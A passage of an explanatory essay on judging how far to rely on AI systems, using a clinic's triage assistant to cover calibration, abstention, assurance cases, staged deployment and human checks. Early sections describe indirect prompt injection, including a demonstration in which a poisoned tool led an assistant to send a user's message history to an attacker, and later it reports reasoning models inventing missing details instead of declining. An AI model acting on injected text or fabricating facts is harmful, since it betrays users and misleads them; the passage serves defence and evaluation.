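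The second answer better explains when a user is justified in relying on the system. The security rule sets a standard for a different claim, that a defence will hold against any attacker, and a supplier who makes that claim should have to meet that standard. A user doesn't need the defence to meet it when hardly anyone has access to the system or anything to gain from making it fail.

However, she has good reason to expect an attack even without a suspect in mind, because the form is open, the gain is worthwhile and each attempt takes little effort. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection. The security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent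 Will Be Compromised* (2026). Check Point sells security products, and its figures don't show how many attacks worked. Still, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can make payments is in the same position as Henry in the town of imitations.

If a receptionist at the clinic learns that patients are sharing phrases that get a quick reply, an "urgent" label on a message with those phrases becomes weak evidence that the message is urgent, but she has no new reason to doubt "routine" labels.

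### What limits on access and permissions can restore

Once an opponent has a method that works, the assistant gets nearly all of her messages wrong. It then makes sense to accept its verdicts on them unchecked only if an error would be less trouble than a check. The clinic can make successful attacks rarer, but it should also limit the harm a successful one can do.

Access limits help with the first aim. The clinic can require patients to log in, cap the number of messages from one account and look into accounts whose messages are often wrongly marked urgent. It can't hide the result completely, because patients will notice how quickly it replies.

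The assistant's permissions limit the harm that hostile text can do. If the assistant can only choose between two labels and write a one-line reason, hostile text can cause a wrong label or a misleading note. If it could also open patients' records and send emails, one message might make it send another patient's record to the attacker. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. The clinic could let the assistant either open records or send emails, but not both, or have a person approve each email.

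Approval works only if the person can see what she is approving. SmarterArticles describes a 2025 demonstration by Invariant Labs in which a tool presented as a source of random facts changed how an assistant used a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. The assistant then sent the user's message history to an attacker while appearing to send an ordinary message.

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that stop outside text from deciding what an agent does next. Multi-CaMeL, a safeguard for groups of agents, allowed no successful attacks on one benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark*. That result again comes from one set of tests. On another benchmark, the agents completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than agents with individual safeguards. Withholding a permission gives more certainty, because no wording can make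 an assistant send an email if the software gives it no way to send one.

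## Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A system that makes too many errors overall can still be usable if its confidence shows where most of them are. At the out-of-hours service where a fifth of messages are urgent, the assistant gives 7,300 "routine" verdicts in every 10,000 messages, and 100 of them (1.4%) are wrong, which is too many for the service to leave all those messages unread. But suppose the assistant states its confidence in each verdict, and 88 of the 100 errors are among the 2,300 verdicts with the lowest confidence. Nurses can read those messages and skip the other 5,000, of which 12 (0.24%) are wrongly marked "routine". The service then spends 2,300 units on reading and loses 2,400 to misses. The total is 4,700 units, compared with 7,300 for reading all the "routine" messages and 20,000 for reading none.

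### Calibration and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of its "90% sure" answers are correct. It discriminates well if it is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other. Each system in this table answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right.

| System | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibrated | Discriminates |
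|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 1,000 | 800 | Yes | No |
| B | 99% on 800, 90% on 200 | 760 and 40 | No | Yes |
| C | 95% on 800, 20% on 200 | 760 and 40 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 95% on all 1,000 | 800 | No | No |

System A's confidence matches its accuracy but gives a user no reason to check one answer rather than another. System B is badly overconfident, yet someone who checked only its "90% sure" answers would find 160 of its 200 errors. The AUC, which researchers used for the sepsis model, measures discrimination. It is 0.5 for A and D, and about 0.88 for B and C.

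The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − average confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* of the *N* answers are in bin *b*. The Brier score looks at each answer separately. If *pᵢ* is the confidence in answer *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

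Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model is 90% sure of three answers, two of them right, and 60% sure of two others, both right. Then

ECE = 3/5 × |0.67 − 0.9| + 2/5 × |1 − 0.6| = 0.14 + 0.16 = 0.30,

Brier score = (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.16)/5 = 0.23.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the tester put all five answers in one bin, the overconfidence and underconfidence would nearly cancel, and the ECE would be only 0.02. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model can also bring its ECE close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy, as system A does. It is harder to get a good Brier score this way. Systems A and C both have an ECE of 0, but their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.07.

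### Why the gap matters most near the error limit

Both measures average over all levels of confidence, but the clinic cares mainly about the verdicts it would accept without reading the message. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 messages marked "99.8% sure routine" are urgent. The assistant is correct on 99.0% of them, so the gap is 0.8 percentage points and adds at most 0.008 to the ECE. But the stated risk was 0.2% and the real risk is 1%, which is five times as high and twice the clinic's limit. Leaving these messages unread loses 2,000 units, compared with 1,000 for reading them.

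A much larger gap can be harmless. If the assistant marked messages as 70% likely to be routine and only half of them were, the gap would be 20 points, but a nurse would read those messages either way.

Some researchers therefore judge calibration by its effect on decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls a measure "actionable" if it limits how much miscalibration can harm decisions based on the probabilities. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which covers whole ranges of confidence, such as everything above a decision threshold. That suits the clinic, which would accept everything above 99.5%. However, a system with a low ECE also has a low cutoff calibration error, so the figure would still be small here. The clinic has to count the errors in that range and compare the error rate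 with its limit.

The check also needs many cases. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of "99.8% sure" takes about 1,500 verdicts without an error. If the confidence figures fail this check, the clinic can ignore them and rely on its "routine" verdicts, which meet the limit on average, but the out-of-hours service has no such fallback.

### How developers get a confidence figure

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. This works well as a measure of confidence when the answer is a single word, such as "urgent" or "routine", but less well for longer answers, because the model divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and all other phrasings of the same answer.

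A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence. This works for almost any task, but *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) found that a model stated different levels of confidence in answers with the same meaning. In a variant, the developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability the model assigns to "true" as the confidence level.

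Measuring confidence by agreement between samples avoids the problem of wording. The developer runs the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one, and a mistake that the model makes every time will get a confidence of 100%.

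Different methods of measuring an AI system's confidence can give different figures for the same answer, so a good test result for one method is weak evidence that another is accurate. A clinic that shows its nurses "90% sure" should test whether about 90% of the answers with that label are correct, even if the supplier has already tested the token probabilities.

### What further training does to calibration

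In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues measured agreement between sampled answers from models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers explain this much as Kalai and colleagues do, by arguing that pretraining tends to remove any miscalibration that a simple adjustment of the model's probabilities would fix.

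However, this adjustment requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is hard if it will reason at length first, and base models that did so were not reliably calibrated. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were not reliably calibrated either.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format, as most products do, added another 2.7 points to the ECE.

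Some of this damage is easy to repair. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) followed four families of small open models through training. Training on comparisons between better and worse answers raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points but barely changed accuracy. The models still ranked their answers about as well as before, so the confidence figures were mostly too extreme.

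Buyers can rarely look up a model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. Calibration has improved in recent agents, but Rabanser and colleagues found that discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures) often has not, so a buyer has to test both.

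### Repairing the figures

Temperature scaling corrects confidence that is too extreme. The developer divides the model's raw scores by a number *τ* before converting them to probabilities. With two labels, this is the same as dividing the natural logarithm of the odds by *τ*. A confidence of 99.8% means odds of 499 to 1, whose logarithm is 6.21. If *τ* is 1.35, the result is 4.60, or odds of about 99 to 1, so the confidence becomes 99%. With the same *τ*, a confidence of 90% becomes 84%.

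The developer chooses *τ* by trying values on cases with known answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found this method the simplest of those it compared and often the most effective. But the method doesn't change which answers get higher confidence than others, so it can't improve discrimination. A value of *τ* that works well on average may also leave the stated confidence wrong near 99.5%, where accuracy matters most to the clinic.

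Conformal prediction works differently. Instead of correcting the probabilities, it gives a set of possible answers and guarantees that the set contains the right one at least, for example, 95% of the time. If the set contains both "urgent" and "routine", a nurse decides. A version for the clinic would limit the miss rate by controlling when the set may leave out "urgent":

1. Take 400 old urgent messages and have the assistant score each one for urgency.
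2. Find the 20th lowest score.
3. Send a nurse every new message that scores at least that high.

If new urgent messages resemble the old ones, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It fails to reach the nurse only if it ranks among the lowest 20, so the chance of a miss is at most 20/401, just under 5%. This limit holds even if the scores are not calibrated.

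The guarantee holds only on average over possible samples and future messages. An unlucky sample of 400 could set the cutoff too high, and the miss rate could be much higher than 5% among patients writing in a second language even if it averages 5% overall. The guarantee also does not limit the share of "routine" verdicts that are wrong. In the epidemic described earlier, urgent messages looked the same as before and the assistant still missed only 5% of them, but its error rate on "routine" verdicts rose to 0.75%.

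The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could be shuffled together without changing the probabilities. Distribution shift can break this assumption. Once a new drug can make a sore throat urgent, some urgent messages will get low scores that no old urgent message had, and the method will give no warning.

Other corrections to stated confidence also depend on the cases developers used to make them. Moon developed a correction on one set of quiz questions, then used the corrected confidence figures to decide which questions models should answer in another set. At a confidence threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had declined them all. When he swapped the two sets, the models instead declined too many questions.

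### When a system should decline to answer

If the clinic's error limit applies to each message separately, the assistant should pass a message to a nurse when its confidence in "routine" is below 1 − 1/200, or 99.5%. Moon traces the general rule to a 1970 paper by Chow: answer only if the probability of being right exceeds a threshold based on the consequences of answering wrongly and of not answering. This rule gives the best possible results if the probabilities are correct.

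Declining more often lowers the error rate among the remaining answers, but it also lowers coverage, the share of cases in which the system gives an answer. At the out-of-hours service, the trade-off might look like this:

| "Routine" verdicts that nurses read, least confident first | Accepted unread (coverage) | Misses | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,300 (100%) | 100 | 1.4% | 20,000 |
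| 1,300 | 6,000 (82%) | 25 | 0.42% | 6,300 |
| 2,300 | 5,000 (68%) | 12 | 0.24% | 4,700 |
| 4,300 | 3,000 (41%) | 5 | 0.17% | 5,300 |
| 7,300 | 0 (0%) | 0 | None accepted | 7,300 |

Reading 1,300 messages is enough to bring the average error rate within the 0.5% limit, but it is not the cheapest policy. Of the next 1,000 verdicts, 13 are wrong (1.3%), so the nurses should read those 1,000 messages too. Of the 2,000 after that, only 7 are wrong (0.35%), and reading all 2,000 costs more than it saves.

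### Whether models decline when they should

A model should also decline to answer when a question has no answer or leaves out essential information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. The study tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it. The reasoning of these two models often included expressions of doubt, but they then made up the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

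Those models are now old, but *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) found something similar with newer models that interpret images and give instructions to robots. When an instruction referred to an object that was not there, the six models declined 41.3% of the time. When the instruction could have meant more than one object, they declined only 2.6% of the time. More reasoning again made models in the GPT-5.4 family less likely to decline.

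A high rate of declining to answer is not necessarily good either. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist, and the models that declined most often also tended to decline more questions about real things.

Models can make some use of their own confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 four-choice questions, then repeated them with the option to decline. A model's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second. In one model, they also altered the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model decline less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

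Following a stated threshold is harder. According to Moon, GPT-4o declined 47% of the questions in that study when it was supposed to answer if it was at least 10% sure. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should have answered every question.

Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate of declining to answer from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the wording of the prompt affected how often the models declined far more than the threshold did.

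He then had ordinary software apply the threshold to corrected confidence figures. The models now answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The clinic should also apply its 99.5% threshold in software instead of writing it into the assistant's instructions. The clinic can then change the threshold without changing how the assistant reads messages, but it still needs reliable confidence figures.

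### A proof about systems that must never be wrong

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove that some systems can avoid error only if they are allowed to say "I don't know". They study consistent reasoning, which means solving a problem correctly however it is worded. In one of their problems, a patient needs a dose of 1 in the shortest time, using either or both of two treatments. If one treatment delivers 1/10 per second and the other 1/2, the answer is to use only the faster one, for two seconds.

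The problem becomes difficult if the rates are given as programs that compute them ever more precisely. Two rates may agree to a million digits and then differ, so that only one treatment is right, or they may be equal, so that any mixture of treatments will do. A system that always answers has to commit to an answer at some point, while either case is still possible.

For collections of problems like this, a program can always be right if each problem comes in one fixed wording. But any program that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory. A program that is allowed to give up can avoid all errors by working for a set time, then outputting either an answer with a proof or "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem in the collection that has a single solution.

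The proof assumes that an AI system is equivalent to a computer program and that questions can be of any length. It also counts a system as trustworthy only if it is never wrong. Bastounis and colleagues defend the assumption of unlimited length by pointing out that a person could scroll through any string of digits and report the last one. But the questions they show how to construct, on which the system fails, are roughly as long as the system's own code. They say shorter ones exist, but these need not resemble anything a patient would write.

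A system can be wrong infinitely often and still have a very low error rate. An assistant with one wrong "routine" verdict in 433 would be consistent with the theorem, and the clinic could rely on it. The researchers also hold that such a system cannot be "almost sure" of its answers, but this claim is about guarantees for every possible input. In ordinary use, 99% of the answers marked "99% sure" could still be right. The result matters much more to someone who cannot accept any errors.

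### What people make of a system's confidence

Good confidence figures do not help users who never see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with the models' usual explanations, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants did only slightly better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

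The researchers then varied the explanations for another 179 people. Participants were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident in those that began "I am sure". They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A nurse might therefore be more willing to accept a "routine" verdict because the assistant wrote two lines instead of one.

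When the researchers looked only at responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because they knew too little to correct a doubtful answer. A nurse who sees "not sure" can do more, because she can open the message.

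Experience can also make people overconfident in a system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence warrants. They argue that the debt builds up when people accept quick, fluent answers instead of checking them. Satisfactory results are common, and serious failures may be too rare to correct the impression those results create.

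Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, but the clinic's figures show how this could happen. A nurse who opens ten "routine" messages a month has a 76% chance of finding no misses in a year. If the share of wrong "routine" verdicts rose to 1%, twice the limit, she would still have a 30% chance of finding none.

Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing uncertainty in a structured form and having people justify important decisions in their own words. They warn that doubts disappear when people turn uncertain output into polished documents. At the clinic, "97% sure routine" could become plain "routine" in a patient's record. The clinic could keep the figure beside the label and add what its tests found, such as "about 1 in 30 messages like this is urgent". It can also look for calibration debt by counting the messages in its logs that nurses leave unread even though the tested error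 rate at that confidence level is above the limit.

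## Deciding how far to rely, and when to decide again

The clinic now has a test result, the findings of five sets of checks and a handful of repairs. None of these alone is enough to decide whether a nurse may leave a "routine" message unread. The test may be sound but apply to last year's software, or the photo filter may work while nobody has checked the night messages. The clinic has to combine the findings into one argument, find its weakest points and decide which uses of the assistant the argument supports.

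### Putting the findings into one argument

An assurance case is a structured, written argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists industries whose standards or regulators require one, including rail signalling, nuclear power, and oil and gas.

The argument has the shape of a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. The clinic's main claim could be that fewer than 0.5% of the "routine" verdicts nobody reads are wrong. It rests on seven others:

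1. The messages in the test resemble the ones now arriving.
2. The clinicians judged the test messages correctly.
3. The results put the error rate below 0.5%, including in each group the clinic chose to test separately.
4. The software in use is the version the clinic tested.
5. Messages outside the task specification go to a nurse.
6. The clinic would notice a change in time to act on it.
7. Nothing else could make the main claim false.

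In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter form of these arguments in which each step is deductive, so the upper claim must be true if all the lower ones are. The seventh claim is there to meet that standard. Without it, someone could accept the other six and still reject the conclusion, for example because a vandal has learned to make urgent messages look routine. The seventh claim is also the hardest to support, and writing it down gives people a reason to look for what the list omits.

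Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the chance of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true with the chance of seeing it if *c* is false:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)).

The score is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the error rate is either 0.23% or exactly the 0.5% limit. The assistant would pass the test of 3,500 verdicts 81% of the time in the first case and about 4% of the time in the second, so passing scores 0.9. A nurse who opens ten "routine" messages a month would find no misses in a year 76% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second, so her clean year scores only 0.16. Fluent notes are equally likely in both cases, so they score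 0. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to exact values, but even with rough grades the clinic would not treat a clean year as if it were a test.

### Looking for reasons the argument fails

People who build a case for a system tend to notice what supports it. Assurance 2.0 and a related method, eliminative argumentation, are meant to correct for this by making them search for defeaters. Eliminative argumentation builds confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and removing them one by one.

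*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) explains that eliminative argumentation sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim, for example when hospital records show 50 emergencies a month among patients whose messages the assistant marked routine. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example when the clinicians saw the assistant's labels before judging the test messages. An undercutting defeater, in this narrower sense, attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Even if the test results are correct, they do not support a claim about January if they all come from July.

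*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most advanced AI models. Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The clinic can close a defeater in three ways. It can refute the defeater if, for example, a technician's report that the software cuts off messages turns out to be mistaken. It can repair the argument, for example by having nurses read messages from patients writing in a second language, for whom the error rate is high. If nobody can rule the defeater out, as with an epidemic, the clinic has to state how much harm it could do before anyone noticed, and someone with the authority has to accept the residual doubt.

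Bloomfield and Rushby limit the rule to credible doubts that would change the conclusion. Without that limit, any vague worry could suspend the whole argument and paralyse the clinic. Anyone who raises a defeater should therefore say which claim it threatens and how.

Barrett and colleagues suggest three rounds of searching, first by the team that wrote the case, then by colleagues who had no part in it, and finally by outsiders. They compare the challengers to a prosecutor whose bias offsets that of the defence. In one example they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it might launch by accident. A clinic could ask its night receptionist and a nurse from another practice to imagine that a patient has died after a "routine" verdict, and write down the most likely cause.

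Engineers disagree about whether resolving a defeater, or doubt about an argument, should increase confidence in that argument. Diemert and colleagues describe one view that refuting a doubt only restores the confidence people had before it was raised, and another that the work of finding and resolving it should add confidence. The second view seems right when the search would probably have found a fatal flaw if one existed, but it is wrong when people raise only doubts they already know how to answer.

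### A record of one doubt

A doubt that someone settled in March is easy to misremember in November, particularly if she has left. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard record for each defeater. It covers what the defeater threatens, why it matters, who examined it, when and where it applies, and how people will deal with it. They filled in one card for a drone that might miss nearby aircraft when its sensors disagree, and another for a circuit made of DNA. The clinic's card for an epidemic might look like this:

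| Field | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Version 2; accepted as a residual doubt |
| Claim affected | Fewer than 0.5% of unread "routine" verdicts are wrong |
| Defeater | If more than about 8.3% of messages are urgent, the error rate exceeds the limit even though the assistant works as before |
| Source | A calculation from the test results; the clinic has not yet used the assistant in an epidemic |
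| Rationale | Only 4% of the test messages were urgent |
| Assumption | The assistant still catches 95% of urgent messages when they are more common |
| Severity | At 12% urgent, 60 misses a month instead of 20 |
| Who examined it | A senior nurse and a hospital statistician; nobody from the supplier |
| Trigger | An outbreak, most likely in winter |
| Where it applies | Every "routine" verdict that nobody reads |
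| Monitoring | A daily count of "urgent" labels and a monthly audit of 600 "routine" verdicts |
| Response | Nurses read all "routine" messages |
| Reliability | The count should show a rise this large within a day or two; the audit detects it in about two months out of three |
| Limitations | Clinicians may not recognise the early symptoms of a new disease |
| Residual risk | About 1.3 extra misses a day until someone notices; the medical director accepts this until 1 October |

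Later readers are more likely to need the entry for assumptions than any other. If a new disease produces unusual symptoms, the assistant may catch far fewer than 95% of urgent messages, and the figures for severity and monitoring will then be too optimistic.

Gohar and colleagues have shown that people can fill in these cards, but they have not yet tested whether the cards lead to better decisions. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Some engineers encourage this abuse when they summarise a case by the number of defeaters resolved, such as "19 out of 20", because the count doesn't show whether the unresolved defeater could be a serious one, such as the epidemic.

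### What 95% confidence would take

A manager who has to approve the decision will want to know how sure she can be of the whole argument. If its seven claims are independent and all have to be true, she can multiply her confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each claim, the result is 0.95⁷, or 70%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, she needs

*p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety argument about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days, and it rested on seven components. Multiplying the confidences in the components, they calculated that 95% confidence in the claim would require about 99.3% in each. Adding up the doubts gives about the same figure, because a total doubt of 5% leaves about 0.7% for each component. With illustrative confidences of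 60% to 90%, multiplying gave 20% confidence in the claim, while adding the doubts gave zero. Barrett and colleagues think 99.3% would be extremely difficult to reach for any of the components, and a complete safety case has many more than seven.

They also doubt that such numbers can be taken at face value. The components are not really independent, since the same staff and budget may support both attack detection and shutdown. Each extra claim lowers the result, so a team that spells out its assumptions gets a worse score than one that leaves them unstated. The inputs are often only someone's judgment. Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts, which made the estimates more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate.

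Other researchers are at least as sceptical. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Graydon and Holloway's review of 12 methods for calculating confidence, all of which could give implausible results. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that no single measurement can capture confidence. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, who mostly relied on peer review, defeaters and checklists, and had concerns about numerical methods.

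A figure of "95% confident" is therefore weak support for a decision to go ahead. The calculation is more useful in reverse, for working out how much confidence the decision needs. If the argument fails and the labels are worthless, 4% of "routine" verdicts will be wrong, and the clinic can tolerate about a 7% chance of that. With seven independent claims, it needs about 99% confidence in each. If the clinic could ensure that a failure would raise the error rate only to 1%, it could tolerate a 35% chance of failure and would need about 94% confidence in each claim. Limiting how badly the assistant can fail reduces how certain the clinic has to be that it won't. A developer whose mistake could contribute to a catastrophe is much less able to limit the harm from a failure.

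Rough numbers can also help in deciding which doubt to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues start with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument or could force a major redesign. They rank the rest by a score, which is higher when the doubt is more likely to be justified, when refuting it would add more confidence, and when investigating it takes less effort. Checking which version of the software is running takes a few minutes, and a wrong version could invalidate the whole test, so the clinic should check the version before commissioning a study of rare diseases.

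### Choices short of yes or no

The argument may support some uses of the assistant and not others. The clinic can narrow the task, add a check, rely on the assistant in stages or refuse to use it. Its decision might combine several of these:

| Output | What the clinic found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" on any message | 72% are false alarms | A nurse reads the message first and decides what to do |
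| "Routine" on an ordinary daytime message | Error rate within the 0.5% limit | Leave unread, with a monthly audit |
| "Routine" on a night message | Error rate of 0.8% | A nurse reads it |
| "Routine" for a patient writing in a second language | Error rate of 2.1% | A nurse reads it |
| "Routine" on a message with a photo | The assistant cannot read photos | A nurse reads it |
| "Routine" on possible chest pain | The clinic will not trade this harm against staff time | A nurse reads it |
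| One-line reason, for a patient's record | 4% contain an unsupported claim; the limit is 2% | Staff may not copy it |
| Either label, for choosing a treatment | Nobody has tested this use | Refuse |

California narrowed a task in this way when its Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways, starting on 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three of the cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes another incident, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction incident had caused no collisions or injuries.

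The ban covered only freeways, and the cars kept carrying passengers in cities. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but closed freeway lanes presumably account for very few of the miles they drive, so the average doesn't refute the regulator's objection. A car can misread roadworks on a city street too, but the same mistake could do far more harm at freeway speed, so the acceptable error rate is lower there.

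The regulator acted because the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to the company's freeway rides in California in 2026. A supplier's announcement that it has fixed a fault is therefore not enough to remove a defeater. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo also stopped using freeways in other states. The order did not require this, but a weakness that appears near San Francisco is a reason to doubt the cars in Phoenix if they run similar software.

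Utah is relying in stages on an AI system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments for the skin. The permission lasts 12 months and is not a state endorsement, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

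By the rule of three, 100 prescriptions without an error would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%, and 500 would lower that bound to 0.6%. So even with a perfect record, the error rate could still be as high as 3% when physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, since a physician who reviews the case afterwards can usually stop the treatment before it does much harm, but it would be reckless for a drug that could kill with the first dose. Even a review of 500 cases would have a 61% chance of missing an error that affects one patient in 1,000, so the weekly samples have to continue for a long time.

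Expanding use in stages works only if someone reviews the results of each stage before starting the next. The clinic could start by leaving only billing queries unread, then add prescription renewals, then messages about symptoms. It should write down beforehand how many errors would stop it from moving to the next stage. If the necessary checks use up everything the assistant saves, or nobody is willing to accept the remaining doubts, the clinic should not use the assistant.

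### Whether a human check helps

The most common remedy for an unreliable system is to have a person approve its output. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone, but on average it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people alone outperformed the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI alone outperformed people.

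Ferrario and colleagues cite this work as evidence that complementarity is still hard to achieve. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they measured people working with much weaker systems than today's. That gives little reason to expect better results now, because as systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person made results worse on tasks of that kind.

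The clinic may still have reason to keep its nurses. A nurse who reads the 2.1% class is valuable even if she is less accurate than the assistant overall, because she may catch errors that it makes. Her value depends on how many she catches. At the out-of-hours service, 100 of 7,300 "routine" verdicts are wrong, and reading them all takes 7,300 units. If she catches a share *s* of the misses, she prevents *s* × 100 × 200 units of harm, so her reading is worthwhile only if *s* is above 37%. A nurse who would normally catch 95% could fall below that if she skims each message to confirm the label she has already seen.

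Bloomfield and Rushby, in their work on AI assurance, write that supervisors tend either to ignore automation or to trust it completely. They also give an example of how people can disregard good evidence when they have misunderstood a situation. In 1989, an engine failed on a Boeing 737 near Kegworth in England. Smoke in the cabin led the pilots to suspect the right engine, because the cabin air on earlier models came from that side. Several instruments correctly indicated the left engine, but the pilots shut down the right one, and 47 people died in the crash. A nurse who expects a case to be routine may similarly overlook the sentence that should alarm her.

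More explanation does not necessarily help people judge when to rely on an AI system. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, reviews experiments in which explanations made people more willing to accept a system's answers, right or wrong. Showing people which features had influenced a prediction had this effect, whereas showing them comparable examples improved their decisions. In a language-model experiment by Kim and others (2025), people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

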